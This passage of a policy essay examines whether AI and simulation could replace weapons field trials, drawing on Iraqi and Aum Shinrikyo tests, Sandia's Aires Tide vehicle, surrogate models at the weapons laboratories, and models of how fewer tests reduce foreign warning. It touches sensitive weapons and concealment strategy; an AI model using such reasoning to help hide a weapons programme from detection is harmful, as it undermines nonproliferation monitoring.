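Iraq's programme was much smaller, with about 500 staff. Its field trials began in early 1988, according to the United Nations (2005). Smithson lists four test locations, including two airfields.

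Israeli and American intelligence agencies began warning of an Iraqi biological programme in the late 1980s, but the warnings Smithson describes were about laboratories, agents and filled weapons, not trials. People who saw the intelligence before the 1991 Gulf War told Smithson that it was "based more on probabilities than evidence".

The bombing campaign provides a rough check on what the agencies knew. Coalition aircraft hit Salman Pak, a research site that intelligence had correctly identified. They did not bomb Al Hakam, the main production plant, which analysts had not recognised even though it was isolated, heavily guarded and laid out like a known chemical weapons site. They also bombed a baby milk factory that had no part in the programme.

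After the war, Iraq cleaned up its sites before the first UN biological inspectors arrived, but the inspectors still found enough to make Iraq admit in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. That August, Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq handed over documents about its field trials and weapons only after he defected, according to the United Nations (2003). Outsiders took more than seven years to reconstruct the trials, and they needed both the war and the defection to do it.

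The documents also showed that the trials had achieved little. Iraq was still flight-testing equipment when the air war began in January 1991. The results were so mixed that UN inspectors thought Iraq was years away from an effective weapon.

In 2002 US intelligence made the opposite mistake, reporting with high confidence that Iraq's programme was active and larger than before the 1991 war. Investigators found after the 2003 invasion that there was no such programme. Western agencies had little reason to find the lack of new field trials reassuring, since the trials of 1988 seem to have gone unnoticed too. If they had been good at spotting trials, the lack of new ones might have made them more cautious.

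### The sheep station

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995. Two years earlier, three members had flown to Perth and asked an estate agent to show them remote farms, saying they wanted to do experiments that would benefit humankind. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), they used front companies to buy Banjawarn, a half-million-acre sheep station, for about $400,000.

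The cult was also interested in the uranium under the property. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, arrived with 24 followers in September 1993, and the group kept a presence in Australia until October 1994.

The next owners found containers of toxic chemicals and called the police after seeing the cult on the news, according to Vice's *A Doomsday Cult Bought This Farm to Build Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Sheep bones and wool from the property later tested positive for sarin. David Parkinson, a former police superintendent who worked on the case, told Beaumont, in *The significant role WA played in the Sarin Gas Attack in Tokyo*, that this proved "they had been testing". The police's conclusion is reasonable, though nobody outside the cult seems to have witnessed a trial.

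Japanese police had better leads at home. The cult killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, according to a chronology by Japan's Ministry of Justice. Within a month, local police had traced purchases of raw materials to one of the cult's front companies, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. In October, a detective disguised as a hiker collected soil near the cult's compound. On New Year's Day 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack, a national newspaper reported that sarin residue had been found there.

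The authorities had already missed an outdoor release in Tokyo, despite having physical evidence, because they were looking for something else. In mid-1993 the cult spread what it hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of its building there. Officials logged about 160 complaints about the smell in four days, photographed the mist and took samples. They suspected that the cult was disposing of bodies, so they had the samples checked for human proteins and found none, Science News' *Cult Anthrax* reports. Nobody identified the anthrax, which was a harmless vaccine strain, until after the subway attack.

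### What computers can replace

Civilian scientists have been trying for years to replace slow or cruel experiments with models. Their results help show what computation might do for weapons makers.

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of new drugs. The agency aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs, and to rely more on computer models, laboratory-grown human cells and existing patient data. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let the makers of many antibody drugs shorten or drop six-month studies in monkeys.

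There is good evidence that models can do some of this work. Luechtefeld and colleagues reported in *Toxicological Sciences* in 2018 that their software classified chemicals for nine kinds of health hazard with 80 to 95 percent accuracy. The software agreed with the standard animal tests about as often as the tests agreed with each other, since laboratories that repeated a test on the same chemical got the same answer 78 to 96 percent of the time.

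But the software had been trained on past tests of thousands of chemicals. It compares a chemical with similar ones already studied, so it is less reliable for a chemical unlike any of them. The weapons laboratories have the same problem with warheads that differ from those in the test archive.

The FDA also isn't proposing to abandon clinical trials. If a model fails to predict a danger, doctors may still discover it when they give the first volunteers small doses under close supervision. For someone who wants a dependable weapon, the nearest equivalent to that last check is the field trial, which comes after animal tests in the laboratory. The FDA's plan is therefore better evidence that computation can replace some laboratory work than that it can replace field trials.

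Designing a living thing is harder than classifying a chemical. In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, and the team had kept viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of the model's training data. Of the 285 designs they built and tested, 16 (about 6 percent) produced working viruses.

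This was a remarkable result, and newer models may do much better, but the researchers had to test the designs to find out which 16 worked. They could tolerate 269 failures because each test needed only a small culture of bacteria. A programme that had to test every candidate outdoors could not work this way. King and colleagues also tested only whether a virus could infect bacteria in a laboratory, so their results don't show how any organism would fare in the open air.

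Models of how gases and particles spread through the air come closest to replacing a field trial. Emergency planners use them to decide whom to evacuate after a chemical accident. Scientists developed and checked these models with outdoor experiments such as Project Prairie Grass, which released a tracer gas nearly 70 times over flat farmland in Nebraska in 1956. Modellers still use its measurements.

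Outdoor releases remained necessary despite half a century of data and faster computers. Hazard models had predicted more harm from chlorine leaks in railway accidents than investigators found. In 2015 and 2016, the US government and its partners carried out nine chlorine releases in the Utah desert, partly to find out why.

The usual standard for these models is modest. Chang and Hanna (2004) suggested in a review of evaluation methods that about half of a good model's predictions should fall within a factor of two of the measurements. An emergency planner can allow for that error by evacuating a larger area, but it would be a serious problem for an army that wanted to rely on a weapon.

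A hazard model also starts with material already in the air, so it doesn't show whether a particular weapon would work as its designers intended. Iraq was still trying to find that out in 1991. Weapons makers could use models to decide which trials were worth holding, and might then hold fewer. As with missiles, the first trials would be the hardest to replace.

### Who would still need trials

A government that wanted dependable military weapons would still have good reason to hold trials. The Soviet Union had large laboratories and indoor test chambers, yet it kept returning to the island for decades. Its plans gave different agents different military roles, which officers could not have assigned confidently from laboratory results alone.

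Iraq, however, deployed weapons that its trials had not shown would work. Shortly before the 1991 war, it filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Smithson thinks they would have worked badly, and one Iraqi missile commander regarded them as weapons of terror with little military use. Saddam Hussein had told his officers in 1984 that threatening to use a weapon could achieve more than using it. A state that mainly wants to frighten its neighbours can tolerate much doubt about whether its weapons work, as South Africa did with its untested nuclear bombs.

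Aum tolerated even more. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult tried to make a bacterial toxin, gave the product to mice and saw no effect. It sprayed large amounts of it around Tokyo anyway, so its attacks were in effect its field trials. When nobody fell ill, the cult eventually moved on to anthrax, which also failed.

The cult apparently did want some evidence about sarin, so the sheep station weakens the claim that such groups don't bother with trials. But a crude test on a few animals would fall far short of the repeated, measured releases of a state programme. A group satisfied with so little evidence has little need for a computer to replace its trials.

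The cult's main problem with biological weapons was a lack of practical skill, which a computer would not have solved either. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, drew on interviews with members of the cult. At its launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemical weapons depended less on such experience.

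If computation had replaced all these trials, foreign governments would have lost very little warning. The Aral Sea site made American analysts strongly suspicious, but they could not confirm their suspicion for more than thirty years. There is no public sign that Iraq's trials or the cult's tests alerted anyone in time. Defectors, inspectors, accidents and purchase records provided far more warning.

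The loss could be greater in future. Satellites now photograph remote places much more often and in more detail than the aircraft of 1957 did, and Smithson expects AI to help analysts interpret the pictures. The purpose of an outdoor test site would probably be harder to hide today. Trials also need soldiers, pilots, animal handlers and builders, any of whom might talk. If a government replaced some of its trials with a small team of modellers, fewer people would know enough to expose the programme as Pasechnik did.

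## What has AI changed in weapons design and testing so far?

AI has made some weapons tests quicker and cheaper to prepare, but there is no public example where it has made a full-scale test unnecessary. Most of the evidence comes from the three US weapons laboratories. They have published a fair amount about their use of AI, but they also want funding for it, so their claims are worth checking against the details.

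### Aires Tide

The laboratories' showpiece is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced it in June and called it "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing".

To design it, engineers connected an AI model to the simulation programs they already used. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, gives an example in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. An engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in place and keeps it from overheating. The AI runs the simulations, compares the results and presents several options. Engineers used to spend most of their time setting up such runs by hand.

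The team used AI to shape the vehicle's internal structure and to decide where to put parts such as sensors, then 3D-printed the body. They printed the largest version, which is 11 feet tall, as seven nested pieces in less than six days, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The laboratories start designing the vehicle |
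| 24 November 2025 | President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for science |
| January 2026 | The team prints a first prototype in carbon fibre composite |
| March 2026 | The five-month period of design, building and testing ends |
| 19 May 2026 | Sandia drops a half-scale version in Utah |
| 24 June 2026 | NNSA announces the project |

Sandia National Laboratories put the usual time for such work at about two years, which makes five months nearly five times as fast, not seven. NNSA's wording suggests that it may have compared only the manufacturing, but it doesn't explain the figure. NNSA also presents Aires Tide as the first product of the Genesis Mission, although the project began a month before the mission did.

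NNSA reports two successful flight tests in May. In each, a balloon dropped a smaller version of Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground. The team recovered one of the two vehicles.

### What the comparison does not show

Neither NNSA nor Sandia names the earlier vehicle used in the comparison or lists the costs included. Turner said only that Sandia had data on similar work. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator not meant for production. If the earlier vehicle had to pass all the checks for regular use, some of the saving comes from skipping those checks.

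The figures also combine the effects of AI and 3D printing. The laboratories could separate the two by printing a conventionally designed vehicle, but they have not reported doing so. Turner's account suggests that AI mostly saved engineers' time, while printing seven pieces at once accounts for much of the saving in manufacturing.

The drops were also much gentler than a missile flight. Without air resistance, an object falling 32,000 feet would reach about 440 metres a second. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 7 kilometres a second, with roughly 250 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram. The drops could show that the vehicle fell stably and that its sensors recorded shock and vibration, but not whether the structure the AI had found would survive the heat of re-entry.

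The engineers still flew the vehicle, and they expect to fly more. Sandia says combining AI and printing lets it "increase the tempo" of flight tests, and Turner's team is considering printing vehicles at the test range. A laboratory that can build a test vehicle in weeks has less reason to limit its flights. Aires Tide is the best-known case so far, but because it is a tool for testing, it offers little evidence on whether a weapon designed in the same way would need fewer flights.

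### AI on the classified network

The AI behind Aires Tide was a commercial model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share the machine, whose uses include studying how plutonium ages. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data.

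The scientists Vox met were calm about this. "It's just more math," said Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator.

Three months after the Venado announcement, the Genesis Mission made such work part of a national programme. Vox describes it as a $320 million initiative that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. NNSA asked AI companies for ideas a week after the president signed the order, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security*. Williams, the head of NNSA, expects the programme to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production, but he writes that there will probably be no "silver bullet" for building thermonuclear weapons quickly.

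Two years earlier, NNSA had set out its conditions for using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) wrote that the agency needs more trustworthy AI than almost any other user because mistakes could be so serious. They wanted the laboratories to check AI results as rigorously as they check simulations, and sometimes to be able to explain how a model reached its answer. Until researchers solve those problems, they said, the laboratories should either restrict AI to validated solutions or keep a person involved in important decisions.

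The second condition depends on how well that person can spot a mistake. An engineer can check an AI-designed bracket by testing one until it breaks, but a physicist reviewing a predicted warhead yield has no new explosion to compare it with.

The strategy also describes a hoped-for use of AI that comes close to replacing some tests. Designers who don't yet know how much heat or vibration a part will face add a generous margin. Ahrens and colleagues thought AI might let designers reduce that margin before any experimental data arrive. If the AI were wrong, the designers would have given up the protection the margin provided.

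### How a surrogate model works

Much of the speed in these projects comes from surrogate models. A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that learns from a simulation and then gives nearly the same answers much faster. Designers build and use one in four steps:

1. They run the full simulation for a wide spread of designs.
2. They train a neural network to predict the simulation's results from the description of each design.
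3. They search the network for promising designs.
4. They run the full simulation again on the best ones.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example from the weapons laboratories. It examines how a shock wave distorts the boundary between two materials, a problem that also affects fusion capsules. The researchers used 1,024 simulations to train a neural network as a surrogate, or fast approximation, for the full simulation. The surrogate takes about 10 milliseconds to run and the full simulation about 30 minutes, which makes the surrogate about 180,000 times faster. Its average error was below 5 percent on designs not used in training.

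The 1,024 half-hour simulations used to train the surrogate would take three weeks to run one after another, though a supercomputer can run many at once. A designer who wanted to try only 40 designs would do better to simulate all 40. The surrogate saves time when someone needs thousands of answers or more, as Livermore's forecasters did when they made about a million calculations before the 2022 ignition shot.

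Designers also have to choose which simulations to train the network on. The fastest fusion simulations treat the capsule as perfectly round, so they overestimate its performance. *The Blind Implosion-Maker* (2019) points out that a design might have a high yield in such a simulation and fail completely in a two-dimensional one. Crilly, Moloney and colleagues (2025), in *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation*, trained their networks on both kinds. The fast runs covered many designs, and the slower runs showed which of them would survive the instabilities that the fast runs left out.

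### Errors that a surrogate inherits

A surrogate's error has two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − simulation) + (simulation − reality)

When researchers check a surrogate against simulations it was not trained on, they measure its error relative to the simulation, but not the simulation's own error. Suppose the surrogate is within 5 percent of the simulation, but the simulation is 40 percent too high, about as far off as the best simulation of the March 2012 fusion shot. The surrogate's answer will then be between 33 and 47 percent too high. More training runs would bring it closer to the simulation, so it would still be about 40 percent too high.

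Even the first part of the error can be large outside the surrogate's training data, and Menon and colleagues warn that theirs may extrapolate poorly. The petrol engine from the discussion of QMU shows why. A network trained only on engines with strong sparks will learn that spark strength hardly matters. Given a very weak spark, it may predict normal power from an engine that would not start.

Searching for the best design makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 designs would all score exactly 100 in the full simulation, and the surrogate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The design that looks best will score about 116 on the surrogate, and the extra 16 points are pure error. In a search of a million designs, the winner would score about 124. (This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice similar designs share errors, so the effect would usually be smaller.)

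This is why Menon and colleagues recommend running the full simulation on the best candidates. But the full simulation has errors too, and a search that relies on it will favour designs whose performance it overestimates. Only an experiment can reveal those overestimates. Designers who use AI to search more widely and move further from familiar designs therefore have more reason to test the design they select.

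### What AI speeds up

AI can help weapons designers in several ways, and they affect the need for tests differently.

Of the changes AI has made, faster calculation has the most evidence behind it. At Los Alamos, Perez and his team used Venado to build models of how atoms in a material push and pull on each other. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that each model took 24 hours instead of weeks. Livermore has used machine learning to keep simulations from failing. Many simulations divide a material into a grid, which can tangle and stop the run if the material swirls. Designers used to fix this by trial and error. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a neural network learned to predict tangles and adjust the grid in time to prevent them.

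Ordinary computing accounts for some of the increase in speed. El Capitan, Livermore's newest supercomputer, is about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, and the laboratory would have bought it even without AI.

AI can also help scientists choose their experiments. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Finding the best experiment combinations to refine nuclear data* (2025), researchers used an AI tool to identify which measurements would most reduce the uncertainty about how plutonium reacts with neutrons at some poorly understood energies. They then took the measurements at Los Alamos and in Nevada. The laboratory thinks this approach could cut the time to produce such data from 25 years to three. Part of the saving would come from running experiments in parallel. Scientists could do that without AI, but they would be less sure which experiments to run.

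This effect can directly reduce the number of tests, because a team needs fewer experiments when it picks them well. But the researchers still had to carry out the experiments the tool picked.

AI may also make the test archive more useful. Los Alamos has a new AI tool for searching its classified documents. Ahrens and colleagues planned to train models on classified data so that new designers could ask about earlier work, and they hoped AI could help trace the causes of defects. AI could also search the records for tests that went unexpectedly wrong, to show how often confident designers were mistaken. JASON's scientists wanted a historian to do this search.

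AI can't recover what the test crews never measured, and the test archive is small. Ahrens and colleagues write that a good model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training examples, and the United States has conducted only about a thousand nuclear tests. Its AI models therefore have to be trained mostly on simulations, and they inherit the simulations' errors.

The most important contribution AI could make is new theory. If a model worked out the physics behind one of the "knobs" that designers now set by matching old tests, designers could trust the codes in conditions further from those tests. The laboratories' public accounts describe faster tools and better searches but no discovery of this kind, though the laboratories might keep one secret.

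### How well AI does physics

AI models can already do much of the routine work of a computational physicist. Menon and colleagues gave a team of AI agents a problem in which a heavy fluid pushes into a lighter one, with ten quantities to vary. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and started with 200 simulations. The two best designs differed in continuous settings, such as density, and in which starting pattern they used. The agents then proposed four follow-up studies that a good graduate student would also have chosen. Two refined the best designs, one each, and the other two swapped the starting patterns to find out which of the differences mattered.

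The campaign took about 1,800 simulations. People approved each follow-up study before it began, but the agents planned the studies and analysed the results.

In an earlier trial with o3, the agents set up and ran 40 simulations in about 40 minutes, work that Menon and colleagues say typically takes an expert days. The best design they found was about 10 percent better than the starting one. On the shock-wave problem, all five attempts found the design with the least distortion, which was fairly easy because a smooth boundary has no ripples to grow. When the researchers asked for the most distortion, the agents found a good design but not the best one. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

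Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, used a similar system to improve a fusion capsule. The AI tried 20 designs in each of nine rounds, and by the last round all 20 passed the threshold for ignition in a surrogate model trained on about 3,000 simulations. They say that using the method for real shots would require calibrating it with experimental data, estimating its errors and checking its predictions against measurements.

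Even a perfect calculation needs facts about the materials. If the car company wants to predict a crash at 120 kilometres an hour with an aluminium frame, an AI model might solve the equations without a mistake, but it also needs data on how that aluminium behaves when it stretches very fast. If the aluminium could be 10 percent stronger or weaker than the company thinks, the prediction is uncertain too.

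Theory can supply some of these facts. Perez's models start from quantum calculations, which describe how atoms interact without a new experiment on each material. But real parts also have impurities and tiny cracks, and two pieces of plutonium of the same age may have come from different batches and spent decades in different conditions. Someone has to examine them to find out how they differ, which is why JASON asked for new measurements of old plutonium in 2026.

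### Could much stronger AI remove most tests?

Some of the people involved expect AI to speed up science greatly. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said on a visit to Los Alamos in 2025 that "what once took years could happen in months". Jason Pruet, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said AI was starting to feel like "the next great foundation for scientific progress", according to Slashdot's *America's Los Alamos Lab Is Now Investing Heavily In AI For Science*. Both men have a stake in AI's success, and both were talking about science in general.

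Shachar and colleagues give a more specific reason for optimism. They write that progress in fusion is partly limited by how fast researchers can use simulations to decide what to try next. If so, experiments are at least sometimes delayed while researchers make that decision.

The history of failed tests offers a stronger argument. Many surprises, such as the membrane's damage to NIF's capsules and the leftover thrust that ruined a Falcon 1 flight, came from known physics that nobody had thought to include. A much more capable AI might identify such problems in advance by working out how each part of a design could affect the others and calculating thousands of possible failures that a human team would never have time for.

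It might also look for designs that don't need precise predictions. France's "robust charge" worked on this principle. An AI model that could search millions of designs might find ones that have wide margins with less added weight.

The opposing case starts with surprises that come from facts nobody has measured, which more thinking can't supply. The laboratories themselves describe their work this way. *Why Los Alamos Leads Public AI Research*, a piece by the laboratory in the Los Alamos Daily Post, says their simulations "hinge on data gathered from real-world experiments", including hydrodynamic tests.

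Faster design work can shorten a weapons programme only so far, because experiments also take time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme takes ten years, six for design and analysis and four for experiments. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the programme takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Even if design became instantaneous, it would still take four. If better choices also halved the time spent on experiments, the total would fall to 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 years. So once AI has made calculation fast, most further time savings come from running fewer or quicker experiments, and a government in a hurry might spend more on them.

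NNSA's budget request fits this pattern. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026) asked Congress for $910 million for simulation and computing in fiscal year 2027. He also asked for $1.5 billion for the programme that carries out experiments on the stockpile, including the new underground test beds in Nevada, and $914 million for fusion experiments. Los Alamos has also carried out a series of plutonium experiments, the first of its kind since 2007.

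NNSA planned most of these facilities years ago, so its budget is weak evidence of whether far more capable AI would change which facilities it needs. GAO reports that NNSA has not updated its overall assessment of its future scientific facility needs, although AI is one of the technologies that could change those needs.

John Hopkins and David Sharp, former Los Alamos physicists, asked how anyone would know if an AI model had found every way a warhead could fail. I find this objection the hardest to answer. A model would deserve a good deal of trust if it correctly predicted the results of several hundred allowed experiments, such as fusion shots, hydrodynamic tests and missile flights, including some results that surprised human experts. It would deserve the most trust for weapons that work in conditions close to those of the experiments. A missile maker could establish that trust with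 a modest number of flights, but a warhead designer would always have to extrapolate to the full explosion.

The two cases are partly compatible. Stronger AI would probably remove many of the tests that fail for reasons someone could have calculated, which are common early in a programme. It would do less to reduce the need for tests that measure a material or confirm that a finished weapon works. The laboratories could study how many tests are of each kind by giving a model the designs of old tests that failed and asking it to predict what would go wrong.

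### Who gains the most

The United States could do that study because it has the records. A country with a test archive can also withhold some old results from an AI model, use the model to predict them, and compare the predictions with what happened. This would be an imperfect form of validation without a new explosion. Designers have spent decades adjusting the codes to match those same tests, so a model that learned from the codes would already have seen the answers indirectly. Nearly all the tested devices were new, so the exercise would provide little evidence about ageing.

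A country that has never tested can build surrogates, run agents and search millions of designs, but it has no explosions to compare the results with. AI could make its designers overconfident, since it would produce detailed and consistent answers from a model that nobody has checked.

Such a country would still gain from AI. Skilled people are scarce in a new weapons programme, and agents that can set up and interpret simulations would replace some of that skill. Livermore has been working since 2019 towards a "virtual design assistant" that would let one expert do more of the work of a team. Williams argues that nobody can simply tell an AI model to design a nuclear weapon and get something useful. The laboratories' version has guardrails configured for their work and runs on computers cut off from outside networks. A government that trained its own model could leave out the guardrails,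 but it would still lack the American data.

AI therefore makes old test results more valuable to the countries that hold them, and more worth stealing. If the laboratories train models on classified weapons data, as Ahrens and colleagues proposed, a thief might learn more from one of those models than from unsorted reports.

Missile makers are in a better position than bomb makers because they can openly build up an archive of test data. North Korea has flown dozens of missiles, and its engineers can use each flight to correct their simulations. AI may help them learn more from each launch, but they still need launches to produce the data.

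## How much warning is lost if there are fewer tests?

If AI let a country run fewer tests, the amount of warning foreign governments lost, if any, would depend on how easily they could detect each test. They can hardly miss the flight of a long-range missile, so a few flights warn them almost as well as many. They often miss small explosives tests and outdoor releases of an agent, so they are less likely to notice a programme that runs fewer of them.

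### The chance of catching at least one test

Suppose outsiders detect each test with probability d, and that detecting one doesn't affect their chance of detecting the next. They miss a single test with probability 1 − d, and all n tests with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

The values of d in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

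| Chance of detecting each test | 1 test | 3 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (perhaps a long-range missile flight) | 95% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 10% (perhaps a small explosives test) | 10% | 27% | 88% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 33% |

A country that cut a missile's test flights from twenty to three would still reveal that the missile exists. But outsiders would know less about how well it worked, because a missile that fails half the time could still succeed in all three flights.

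If outsiders detect only one test in ten (d = 0.1), the same cut lowers their chance of any warning from 88 to 27 percent. The warning also tends to come late. With no limit on the number of tests, the first one they detected would be, on average, the tenth.

For missiles, nearly all the warning comes from the first test flight or two. Later flights, which simulation is most likely to replace, add very little. A country would have to forgo test flights altogether to deprive its rivals of this warning.

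The formula can exaggerate the loss for hidden tests, because detections are not really independent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that analysts have identified the test site, and that they detect one test in three if they have. On average they still detect one test in ten, but their chance of any warning is only 30 percent with twenty tests and 21 percent with three. Cutting the number of tests from twenty to three therefore lowers the chance of warning by 9 percentage points, instead of the 61 given by the formula. Iraq's field trials of 1988 may have been like this. If foreign agencies didn't know where to look, they would have learned little from more trials.

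Outsiders may also learn about a weapon without seeing a test, for instance from a defector. If such evidence had an independent 60 percent chance of exposing the programme, cutting twenty hard-to-see tests to three would lower the total chance of warning from 95 to 71 percent.

### What silence is worth

Seeing no tests is also evidence if outsiders would probably have seen one. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and a 90 percent chance that they would have seen a test by now if it had one.

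Of 1,000 countries like this, 100 would have programmes, and 10 of those would have shown no test. The 900 countries without programmes would have shown no test either. So of the 910 countries that had shown no test, 10 would have a programme, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose simulation has replaced so many tests that analysts would have only a 30 percent chance of seeing one from a given programme. They would see no test from 70 of the hundred programmes, and those 70 are about 7 percent of the 970 cases in which no test is seen. Seeing no test would therefore lower their estimate only from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

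The loss is greater when a country is already under suspicion. If the analysts start at 50 percent, detecting no tests lowers their estimate to about 9 percent in the first case but only to 41 percent in the second. A government might decide against bombing at 9 percent but not at 41. Fewer tests could therefore harm a country that has no weapons programme, because it would have more trouble convincing others that it has none.

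Fewer tests also make alarms less convincing. Suppose analysts initially see a 10 percent chance that a programme exists, would detect each test one time in ten, and face a 5 percent chance of a misleading signal, such as an odd tremor, whether or not there is a programme. An alarm would raise their estimate to about 66 percent if a programme would hold twenty tests, but only to about 41 percent if it would hold three. The dispute over the 2020 tremor at Lop Nur shows how long governments can argue about a single ambiguous signal.

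### A model of hiding and finding

Two political scientists, Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model of how AI might change the chance of catching a secret nuclear programme. They compare technologies that help a country build a bomb unnoticed, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software, with technologies that help outsiders find it, such as satellites and software that searches trade records. Each group gets a score, and their index is the difference:

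index = hiding score − finding score

The hiding score starts at 20 and the finding score at 50, so the index starts at −30, with outsiders well ahead. The hiding score follows an S-curve, rising fast at first and levelling off at 120. The finding score rises in steps, because Allison and Herzog think governments mostly improve detection after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

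They use three growth rates for the hiding score, which they describe by how long it would take to double if it had no ceiling:

- 36 months in "Limited AI", based on the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images;
- 25 months in "Disruptive AI", the time between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3;
- 7 months in "Transformative AI", the rate at which some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025.

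Each rate has two detection scenarios. In the ordinary one, the finding score rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In the "moonshot", governments spend heavily and the score rises by 12 points in year 1, 10 in year 3 and 10 in year 6.

The index determines the chance that outsiders catch a secret attempt. With ordinary detection, outsiders catch about 98 percent of attempts when they are ten points ahead on the index and 12 percent when they are ten points behind. The chance never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt somewhere in the world every 20 years. In one version of the model, that rate can quadruple when hiding becomes much easier, because more countries are tempted to try.

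The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Growth of hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, more countries tempted | Moonshot, more countries tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection could contain the risk if AI advances moderately. If it advances very fast, they think governments would gain more by controlling AI models and exports, and by giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

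### What drives the results

If the attempt rate stays constant, the results depend almost entirely on when the hiding score overtakes the finding score. Soon after that, outsiders miss about 90 percent of attempts, so at 0.05 attempts a year, 0.045 a year go undetected. In Transformative AI with ordinary detection, the hiding score overtakes the finding score after about 1.1 years. Over the remaining 8.9 years, that rate gives 0.40 undetected attempts, which matches the paper's figure and corresponds to a 33 percent chance of at least one.

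This also explains why the moonshot delays the crossover by only about four months in that scenario. Its later upgrades can't reverse the crossover because Allison and Herzog set the finding score to end at 82 and let the hiding score reach 120. The excellent result for Limited AI is also fragile, because by their equations the hiding score would overtake even the moonshot's finding score about four months after the ten years end.

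The results are most sensitive to how many more countries would try if hiding became easy. If the attempt rate could rise sixfold instead of doubling, the expected number of undetected attempts would more than double.

The paper ranks the minimum chance of detection second, but its figures conflict. In the main text, raising the minimum from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. In the appendix, lowering it from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by only about a quarter. The appendix figure is consistent with the paper's equation, which implies that raising the minimum from 10 to 15 percent would reduce the risk by about 6 percent. The paper also reports that the ceiling on the hiding score and the point at which more countries are tempted can each shift the result by about 40 percent, although it calls these effects secondary.

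The scores don't measure anything, and Allison and Herzog say that the model is not meant to predict the future. The model's growth rates come from technology in general. Nobody knows whether doubling an AI model's abilities would make a secret enrichment plant twice as easy to hide. It seems unlikely, since the plant would still need machinery, power and uranium.

The attempt rate is also an assumption. It comes from giving about ten technically advanced countries a 0.5 percent chance each of starting a secret programme in any year. The rate is compared with the number of secret programmes uncovered since 1991, but that count leaves out any that were never found.

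Allison and Herzog's model doesn't include the number of tests. They mention that simulation can help a country avoid visible testing, but they count this as part of the hiding score, with all the other factors. They do show why a detector that arrives in year 1 can be worth more than a better one in year 6. But their model can't show how much warning a particular missing test would have given.

### Demonstration and surprise

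A country that could skip a test might hold it anyway. The physicist David Wright points out that a government would want to know how likely a missile is to blow up on the launch pad before putting a nuclear warhead on it. Soldiers also need practice launching missiles, which they don't get from an AI model that improves the design.

Some tests are meant to send a message to other countries. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* reports that in December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated that the United States would test nuclear weapons and their delivery systems "on an equal basis as others". His reason was what rivals were doing, and better simulation would not change that. The article also cites a CNN report that Energy Secretary Chris Wright and NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, did not think a return to nuclear testing was feasible.

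A country that fears attack has the opposite incentive, to avoid visible tests until it has a weapon it can use. Allison and Herzog describe a strategy they call hiding, in which a government builds its weapons in secret and reveals them only when the arsenal is finished. If rivals find out early, they may impose sanctions or bomb the programme.

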